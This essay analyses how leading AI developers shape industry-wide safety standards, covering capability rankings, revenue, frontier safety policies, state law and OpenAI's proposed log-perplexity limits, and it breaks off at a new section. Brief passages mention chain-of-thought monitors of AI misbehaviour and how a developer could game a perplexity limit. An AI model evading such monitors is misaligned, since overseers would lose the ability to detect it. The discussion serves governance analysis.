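# Asymmetric Obligations of a Dominant Developer in Industry-Wide AI Safety Standards

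## What makes a developer dominant and its obligations unequal

An AI safety standard is a shared rule on how companies test, secure, report on or limit their AI models. In late 2026, the companies with the strongest models are also drafting such rules for everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a common standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), and each has published its own plan for how governments should regulate AI. Smaller companies would have to work under the resulting rules, and at least one objects loudly. The dispute is partly about safety, but also about whether the rules bind the companies writing them and how much they burden everyone else.

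A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. It may publish a frontier safety policy, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and what it will do if it finds them. Such a policy becomes a standard when it applies to several companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute required. One example is the White House accord of September 2026, which Austin (2026) describes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* as an agreement to self-regulate.

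Calling an AI developer dominant can mean that it has the best model, that it has power over its market, or that other companies end up following its rules. These three traits occur together less often than one might expect.

### Who is ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top spot for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

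That figure exaggerates how often the lead passes from one company to another, because it also counts the times a company's new model overtakes its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the same company was in front for more than six months. Some of the changes are also too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a new leader, even one inside the margin of error. In its June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were effectively tied at 161.3 and 161.0, since each score had an uncertainty range more than ten points wide.

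It is hard to call any single company technically dominant for more than a few months. By the autumn, which company led also depended on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By November 17, a new OpenAI model was second, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Google was third. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found the same two models at the top of Epoch AI's index.

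The gap between this small group and many of the others lasts longer. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score the previous November, so the lag was about seven months. The real lag may be longer, since Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize them more heavily for the benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. Some closed models trail as well. Grok 4.3 Beta, which xAI released in April 2026, scored 148.9, slightly less than GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier.

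The lead within the small group of top developers changes within weeks, while the group stays months ahead of many other developers. That is a good reason to call the whole group dominant, and not only the developer that currently ranks first.

### Who has the customers

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to competitors. Revenue is a poor measure of it, but it is what the companies disclose. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which drew on the company's filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its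 revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The gap would probably be narrower if both companies used the same accounting.

Anthropic's position is strong but very new. The company earned $386 million in 2024. By September 2026, more than half of the Fortune 500 were each bringing it at least $100,000 a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Yet five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, which gives those customers bargaining power. Growth has also slowed, and Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss.

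OpenAI priced its newest flagship 20% below the previous one, according to Artificial Analysis. Companies that feel safe from competition do not usually cut prices like this. The cut has not produced a surge in revenue so far. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

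However, entering the market is expensive. Financial Express reported that Anthropic has committed to roughly $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. The leading developers may be competing hard on price while very few newcomers can afford to enter the market.

Competition law defines dominance more narrowly. An authority or court normally has to define a market and then show that a company has lasting power in it. High revenue or an open investigation is not enough to establish this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that handles both consumer protection and competition, began an industry-wide probe of AI companies in 2026. Austin describes its subject as potential harms to consumers, which is a separate question from whether any developer is legally dominant. In the looser sense, a "dominant developer" is one developer, or a small group, whose technical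 lead, market share or political access lets it set norms that others must follow, whether or not a regulator considers it dominant.

### Who has a hand in the rules

A developer's influence over the rules is only loosely related to its technical rank. Meta's Muse Spark was about three points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026. Yet Meta is one of the five developers, selected as the most vocal, whose policy statements *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares.

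The five developers disagree about oversight. Anthropic proposes a new agency that could test frontier models and block a release. Google prefers an industry-funded, government-supervised body, and developers would certify their own models to it. OpenAI would build up the existing federal testing centre and leaves open whether it could block a release. Microsoft's 2023 plan would have a regulator license both models and the data centres that train them. Meta rejects any review before release and argues that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead.

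These disagreements are too wide for the industry to have a single position, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have found enough common ground to plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* expected by early 2027. Influence over standards can also outlast the lead that produced it. A company may lose first place in seven weeks, but if its testing method is part of a standard by then, its competitors will still be using that method years later.

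### One testing rule, two developers

A shared standard can affect developers unequally through who writes it, whom it binds, who pays to meet it, and whom outsiders check. The following hypothetical case illustrates all four.

Suppose a leader, Alder, earns $10 billion a year from its models, and a smaller rival, Birch, earns $200 million. Under the same rule, before releasing a new flagship model, each company must test whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and must publish the results. The tests cost $20 million and take six weeks. Each company releases one flagship a year.

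Alder's engineers wrote the rule by tidying up the tests they were already running and offering them to the industry, so Alder complies on the first day without changing anything. Birch has to replace its own tests, which may be better than Alder's.

The rule also binds the two companies in different ways. For Alder it is a voluntary commitment, which its board can rewrite if it becomes inconvenient. Birch made no such commitment, but it sells its models through a cloud company that copied Alder's rule into its contracts, and it loses its contract if it skips the tests. If a statute covering both companies replaced the commitment and the contract, this inequality would disappear but the other three would remain.

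A $20 million compliance bill is 0.2% of Alder's yearly revenue and 10% of Birch's. Alder may have more to lose from delay, however. If leads last about seven weeks and Alder alone spends six of them testing, it gives up most of its time in the lead, whereas if every developer waits six weeks, their order stays the same. Alder therefore has the same reason to want Birch under the rule whether it cares only about safety or only about winning.

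Either developer could face the stricter checks. Governments, journalists and outside researchers all want to examine the strongest model, so Alder gets inspected while Birch submits a form that nobody reads. But if Alder also pays for the inspecting body, Alder's examiner depends on it for money, and Birch has to open its records to an organisation that its main competitor funds.

### Limits and practices

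The rule in this story is a practice requirement. It obliges a developer to carry out work such as testing, reporting or security, however capable its models are. A capability limit, by contrast, forbids developers to build or release models above a set level of capability until they meet some condition.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on log-perplexity, a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, where lower is better. The post does not say where the first limit should lie. It also calls for practice requirements, including shared norms for evaluating powerful models and shared standards of transparency.

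The two kinds of standard burden different companies. A capability limit first binds the developer nearest to it. A limit set just above Alder's current model stops Alder but lets Birch keep improving until it catches up. The limit doesn't restrict Birch on the day it takes effect, but it prevents Birch from pulling ahead for as long as it lasts. That is a loss for Birch if its investors put in their money hoping it would pull ahead.

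A required practice that costs every developer the same amount is the greatest burden for the one with the least revenue. But revenue is only a rough guide to what a developer can afford, since frontier companies also rely on investors' money. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $10 billion, and was raising new funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A small developer with losses as large relative to its size might not find anyone to cover them.

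Capabilities spread from large developers to small ones, so exempting small developers or giving them cheaper tests is a risky remedy. If followers trail by seven months, the dangerous skill that justified testing Alder's model this spring may appear in Birch's by winter, and the exemption would let that model go untested.

### Two readings of the same conduct

On one view, the leaders are restraining themselves and trying to bring others along. They have the strongest models, so they meet new dangers first. A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful, so it might offer a conditional commitment, which holds only if other developers make or keep a similar one. Some of the leaders' conduct fits this view. OpenAI published internal measurements of its progress while admitting that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Anthropic is asking for an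 agency that could block Anthropic's own releases. The Straits Times reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he called in September for slower development.

Critics say the leaders are protecting their position. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not dispute the need for guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses and has its own interest in a lighter burden, so its charge needs the same caution as the leaders' assurances. Austin, writing from the public's side, worries that the AI body planned by the three companies would not answer to a government regulator. The companies modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through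 which American brokers regulate themselves, but that authority does answer to one.

Both views predict much the same proposals, so reading the proposals more closely will not distinguish between them. A leader that fears its own technology wants a rule for everybody because stopping alone does little good, but a leader that fears its rivals can also want one if those rivals will find it harder to meet. It would be more informative to see what a leader does when its own rule blocks a release, especially when a competitor has just gone ahead with one.

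## How one developer's safety rules become rules for others

Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). On January 1, 2026, a California statute began to require the largest frontier developers to write and publish a similar document. Between those dates, some parts of the idea were lost as it spread from one company to its competitors, then to an international summit, and finally to lawmakers.

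### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's safety rules built on voluntary commitments that it and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test their models for biological and cyber risks, protect the models' trained parameters (the weights) from theft, and share what they learned about misuse. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not specified how a bad test result would affect the decision to release a model. They also had not specified when a company should publish its weights, a question on which they disagreed.

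A frontier safety policy addresses the first of these gaps with an if-then rule. The developer names a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model crosses it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

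The idea came partly from outside Anthropic. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Anthropic clearly hoped that others would adopt the idea. In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, it wrote that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable."

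OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety policies of their own when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to set out how they would evaluate their models for severe risks and respond to those risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only three of the sixteen had released a detailed policy before signing. The commitments stated high-level objectives, so a company looking for a detailed example had three to work from, all by leading developers.

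Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none.

### What the later policies kept

METR first compared the three early policies and identified nine elements they shared. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, it checked all twelve policies for the same nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
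|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Amazon lacks only the conditions for halting development. Cohere, whose chief executive accused the American developers of forming a cartel, has four.

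The elements that every company adopted are mostly easy to promise. A commitment to stop is harder, and a third of the companies did not commit to stopping development. The last item in the table, a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing, matters because a developer that tests half-heartedly will get a low score that doesn't reach the threshold. xAI and the coding company Magic both have thresholds, but METR found no such commitment from either.

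A tick in METR's table does not show how strong a promise is. xAI's document lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize." Magic named four threats and promised to develop detailed tests for them before deploying frontier coding models.

Companies that did copy stayed close to the original. Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons is met when a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's threshold refers to novices with basic relevant training, and G42's to someone with only introductory experience of biology. All three companies measure danger by how much a model adds to what a person with little training could do alone.

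Some of the missing elements may have an innocent explanation. A company whose models are well behind the frontier has less reason to plan for halting development than one whose next model might cross a threshold.

### From pledge to statute

California's Senate Bill 53 made the document a legal requirement. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the company decides where those thresholds lie. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a little more demanding on this point. Its signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

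Anthropic endorsed the California law and acknowledged that it drew on existing practice, describing the requirements as "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow." It said the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning these practices as competition grew. That is a gain, because until then any of the twelve companies could legally have withdrawn its policy.

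The gain, however, covers only part of what the companies had promised. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting the statute's requirements and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go further. OpenAI (2026) made the same split in May 2026, when it covered its legal obligations in *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* and left the practices that go beyond them in the Preparedness Framework. A company can still withdraw any commitment that appears only in its voluntary document, and Anthropic issued a third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

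Lawmakers took the form of their rules from the leading developers, but OpenAI's list of risks seems to have grown once it was also writing for regulators. METR lists three areas of risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's document for regulators also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### What the five companies want governments to require

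The next step would be a federal law, and the large developers have said what they want in it. If they are mainly trying to make their own practices mandatory for everyone, their proposals should resemble what they already do.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want developers to be required to publish a framework, and all three already have one. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) gives as one argument for the requirement that most frontier labs "already have such frameworks." Google also wants common standards to follow later, building on efforts such as Google DeepMind's own framework.

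Google's plan for audits also starts with light requirements. Once a year, an auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report. The report would then go confidentially to Google's proposed industry-funded body. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, and given his position, he probably chose the word deliberately. Google asks for more in the longer run, when auditors could test models against common standards. It also hopes that other governments will automatically accept models verified in the United States, which would extend the same standards abroad without another round of drafting.

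Anthropic proposes many measures that no developer can impose on itself. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks published when the model is released. Anthropic has published both for years. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the full proposal, which adds a risk report every six months and an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and could publicly disagree with it. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and the government would have some way to block or deter dangerous releases.

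The blocking power is the demand hardest to explain as self-interest, but Anthropic hedges it by offering several versions. In one, the agency would have to go to court. In another, it could act only on a fixed list of violations, such as a missing evaluation, and not on its own judgment of the risk. Anthropic adds that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. A legislator could adopt the milder options and still claim to be following Anthropic's plan.

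The rules OpenAI requests are closer to what it already does. Its *Public Policy Agenda* (OpenAI, 2026) calls for a legal requirement that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI was among the first companies to agree to work with CAISI voluntarily. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a September post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for a duty to monitor models for behaviour that violates human intent. He also described monitoring of this kind that OpenAI had introduced for its Astra model.

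A required test also matters less if failing it has no consequence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* found that under OpenAI's more detailed blueprint, the evaluator could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would hardly slow developers down.

OpenAI's position shows signs of changing, however. Lehane called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, and for prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a developer's model breaks into and damages. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He conceded that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

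Meta is an odd case. It publishes the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doesn't propose in *The Future is for Everyone* that every developer should have to publish such a document. He wants developers to give the government partly trained models, along with engineers who can use them to secure critical systems. He presents this as a new idea and doesn't claim that Meta is doing it yet.

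Zuckerberg does, though, encourage other companies to adopt one of Meta's own arrangements. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each release against them. He thinks an industry-wide version would help.

Microsoft's position is the least certain, because Pielemeier and colleagues take it from a 2023 blueprint and it may have changed in the three years since. Besides the licences for models and data centres, Microsoft wanted developers to notify the government before large training runs. It also wanted "safety brakes" that would let the operators of critical infrastructure disconnect a misbehaving system. A licence would be a new burden for Microsoft too, so the company was asking for more than it already did.

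Overall, the proposals match the companies' practices most closely on disclosure. They diverge on what should happen after a bad result, which the published policies also covered in the least detail.

### Why the copying needs no plan to exclude anyone

One developer's safety rules could become rules for others even without a deliberate strategy. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them work for the companies that build such models. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) count this expertise as an advantage of letting industry and other interested groups develop standards together, but they acknowledge that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. A product can also become a standard without anyone drafting one. Their example is CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for computing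 on its chips, which was once almost indispensable for training advanced models.

Adapting an existing text also takes much less work than writing a new one. METR's *Published company policies* offers help and example drafts to any developer that wants to write a policy, including a draft for companies that have not reached the frontier. The draft by METR (2025) has ready-made sections on choosing evaluations, preparing for serious incidents and keeping records. METR stresses that its drafts are illustrations and not recommendations, but a small company with a deadline may give that distinction little weight.

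Legislators also save effort by copying existing rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane urged states to pass matching laws until they add up to a national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism." He wrote that California established the disclosure requirements, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. A state that follows this advice gets a bill that large developers have already said they can accept.

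The exemptions in the proposals, and Anthropic's decision to raise its revenue cutoff, also count against the idea that the leading developers designed these rules to keep small competitors out. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, mentioned possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Its 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million and counted only revenue from AI. The framework would also apply only to companies that develop models requiring more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. Google's provisional threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Birch, the smaller developer in the earlier example, earns $200 million a year, so Anthropic's framework would exempt it unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

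### The first author's assumptions

A rule can still favour the developer that first wrote it, even if nobody intended it to. The early policies came from companies that mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Such a company can add safeguards after release, watch for misuse and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes its weights can do little of this once people have downloaded them, so it must make nearly all its safety decisions before release. A template written for private models is less useful for those decisions.

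Following the template also depends on having specialist staff. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would help someone make a biological weapon by measuring how much it helped novices and how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Developers may need biology experts to design such tests and judge the answers. METR's example draft has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources for them, but a young company may lack both the team and the resources.

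The choice of risks is the most serious part of the objection. Anthropic's proposal concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which its customers could face today. Cohere has four of the nine elements in METR's count, but METR took those elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to do well. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* similarly argues that Google is helping to define "what counts as an AI problem."

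Defenders of the approach can reply that the template leaves developers room to differ. Cohere and Nvidia both included discrimination in their policies. California lets each developer define its own thresholds, and the proposed exemptions would spare many companies that couldn't staff a biology team. Mueller and Yoo would add that the fair comparison is with the rules a legislature could realistically have written, not with perfect ones. No government had tested rules to offer in 2023.

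The reply answers the complaint about staff well, but the one about risks less well. If each developer may set its own thresholds, a careless one can choose thresholds that its models will never reach, so the same looseness protects both that developer and Cohere. Mueller and Yoo are also defending standards that companies, academics and civil society groups develop together in an open process, but the first frontier safety policies were company documents, and three companies had settled the basic form before most others had written anything.

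## How the choice of measurement and limit decides who must adjust

Unlike the thresholds each company sets in its own frontier safety policy, a common limit on development needs one number for everybody. The choice of measurement affects which developer has to stop first. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as one basis for such limits.

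### The figures behind the proposal

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then use further training and other techniques to draw out what it can do. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so a measure of how well a model predicts text should stay useful even as benchmarks go out of date.

Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a newer model began solving them in quick succession. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. A limit on the result of that research would apply no matter how much of it AI had done.

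Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate." Do the same for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

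Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token given the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a probability of one half adds 0.69. The third column of the table below converts OpenAI's scores back into probabilities, using the geometric average.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to the score |
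|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The last row is an extrapolation from very few points. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear in the next window. In his newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but questions the causal link between the score and new abilities. Models have been improving in many ways at once, so a falling score and a new skill could arrive together without one explaining the other.

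OpenAI's own chart gives some reason for doubt because, as thezvi points out, the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ, although the models are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason step by step. Such reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity, which Pachocki lists among the weaknesses of his measure. An industry-wide limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, but hardly any of the work on reasoning.

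He also admits that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller falls in the score would mean larger gains in ability. A limit close to the floor would therefore have to be very precise, and the window that worries Pachocki is only 0.02 wide.

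### The same text, two scores

The first weakness Pachocki lists is that scores are hard to compare between companies, because their test texts and training data differ. He doesn't mention that companies also split text into tokens differently, which can change the score even when two models predict equally well.

Suppose Alder and Birch, the leader and the smaller rival from the earlier example, test their models on the same text of 600 bytes. Each model's negative logarithms add up to 117, so the two models gave the whole text the same probability. Alder's software cuts the text into 130 tokens, and 117 divided by 130 is 0.90. Birch's software cuts it into 180, which gives 0.65. Under a limit of 0.70, Birch appears to have crossed the limit, while Alder is still well above it. To be equally strict, Birch's limit would have to be about 0.51 if Alder's stayed at 0.70.

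Dividing by bytes instead of tokens corrects this. Both models then score 0.195 per byte, or 0.28 in the usual unit, bits per byte. The number of bytes depends on the text, not the model, so a company can't change it by choosing different tokens.

David Manheim raised this objection on the forum LessWrong on the day of the proposal, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees soon replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens was not hard.

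They were right about the arithmetic, and Manheim conceded that the words "and other measurements" in Pachocki's text leave room for a correction. But he argued that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. OpenAI did say openly that comparison was a problem, which weakens the charge somewhat. Still, if the first draft had become the rule, Anthropic would have had to argue for a change that would look to most outsiders like a request for special treatment.

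OpenAI's own series may have a similar flaw. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart might not correct for the new token set OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. With a larger set, a text usually splits into fewer tokens, which raises the score per token and makes a model look worse. If OpenAI made no correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could partly be an artefact of the new token set.

So far one other developer has published a comparable figure. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to test on OpenAI's text. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called that access a special case. He suggested that comparisons across the industry would need different test texts and might need to be measured in bits per byte.

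Dividing by bytes still leaves the choice of whose text to use. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most. He concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Code would also be a poor test of a rival's model trained mostly on prose. That model would predict OpenAI's code badly and seem further from the limit than its general ability warrants, while a model from a company whose programmers write much as OpenAI's do would seem closer.

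A limit on log-perplexity also reverses the usual incentive to cheat on a benchmark, because a company gains by predicting the test text badly rather than by training on it. It could do this, for instance, by removing similar code from its training data. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to David Manheim, thought it would surely be easy to worsen the score while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Manheim answered that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that deliberately doing worse on a particular dataset would be trivial.

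Keeping the test text secret would make this harder. But then somebody would have to hold the text and run every company's model on it, and Pachocki doesn't name anyone to do it in his post.

### Who stops first

The post is also vague about when developers may go past the limit. The condition is a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI, and the only example given is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing models to work less well as models improve. He gave no date for a first limit to take effect, as reported in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*.

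These gaps matter because they decide which company the limit hurts. Suppose developers have solved the measurement problem and agreed on a limit of 0.70. Alder's best model is at 0.74, Birch's is at 0.84, and each company improves by 0.01 a month. Alder reaches the limit after four months and has to wait. Birch reaches it after fourteen, so if the limit stays in place, Alder loses its entire lead in pretraining. Alder can still improve its models through later training, which the limit doesn't count.

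Suppose Alder builds the required monitor in month eight. Pachocki would hold the limit until "our ability" to monitor AI is good enough, but "our" could mean the industry's ability or each developer's. If it means the industry's, Alder's success lifts the limit for everyone. Alder resumes with its lead cut from 0.10 to 0.06, and Birch never has to stop.

If each developer needs its own monitor, Alder moves past the limit in month eight, while Birch reaches it in month fourteen and stays there until it can build or license a monitor. By month twenty Alder's lead is 0.12, larger than at the start, so in this case the same limit protects the leader.

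Alder is also more likely to build the monitor first, because a monitor for very capable models must be tested on such models, and Alder has them. The rule could require Alder to license its monitor on fixed terms, or it could specify what a monitor must be able to detect and allow any method that meets that requirement. Either would help Birch, but under the second option Birch would still have to do the research.

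It is mostly unknown how far the real companies are from a limit. OpenAI has a model at about 0.76, compared with Microsoft's 0.819, so a limit of 0.70 would probably stop OpenAI before Microsoft. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI picked the measure to hold back followers, since Microsoft is just one follower.

Anthropic and Google matter more, and thezvi urges both to publish their scores. Anthropic may have legal reasons for its silence, since it has just sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period, which limits what it can say, until December 14. If Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in pretraining, a common limit would stop Anthropic first.

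That possibility makes the cynical view somewhat more plausible. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report, quotes an anonymous online commenter who accuses OpenAI of begging for a freeze before its money runs out. The comment isn't evidence of OpenAI's motive. But a freeze is worth most to a company that expects to fall behind, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI expects that.

### Limiting computing power instead

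The obvious alternative is to limit the computation used to train a model. A developer knows this figure before training begins. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make its own estimate. The token count depends on how a company divides up text, but the amount of work the hardware does in a given training run doesn't depend on what the company calls a token. These advantages help explain why some lawmakers already use computing thresholds to decide which developers a statute covers.

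Companies differ in how much ability their models gain from the same amount of computation. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wrote that perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computation alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the current acceleration. A cap on computation first binds the company with the largest data centres and favours the one with the most efficient methods. If Alder has both, it may lose less from the cap than Birch hopes, because it can keep improving its methods at a cap that Birch has not yet reached.

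Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power. He objects to Pachocki's plan mainly because it limits finished models but not research. Developers would keep finding better methods while they waited, and if China stole those methods, he expects the pause would probably end suddenly. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If no one does, a limit tied to a milestone could become permanent or, more likely, companies could abandon it.

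His argument works best for a cap that covers research as well as the largest training runs. A narrower cap is easier to evade, because a company could split one large run into several smaller ones, or move computation into later training and the production of training data, and report only the computation that counts toward the cap. A broad cap prevents some of this evasion, but checking compliance requires looking at nearly everything a company does with its chips.

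### Testing for dangerous abilities

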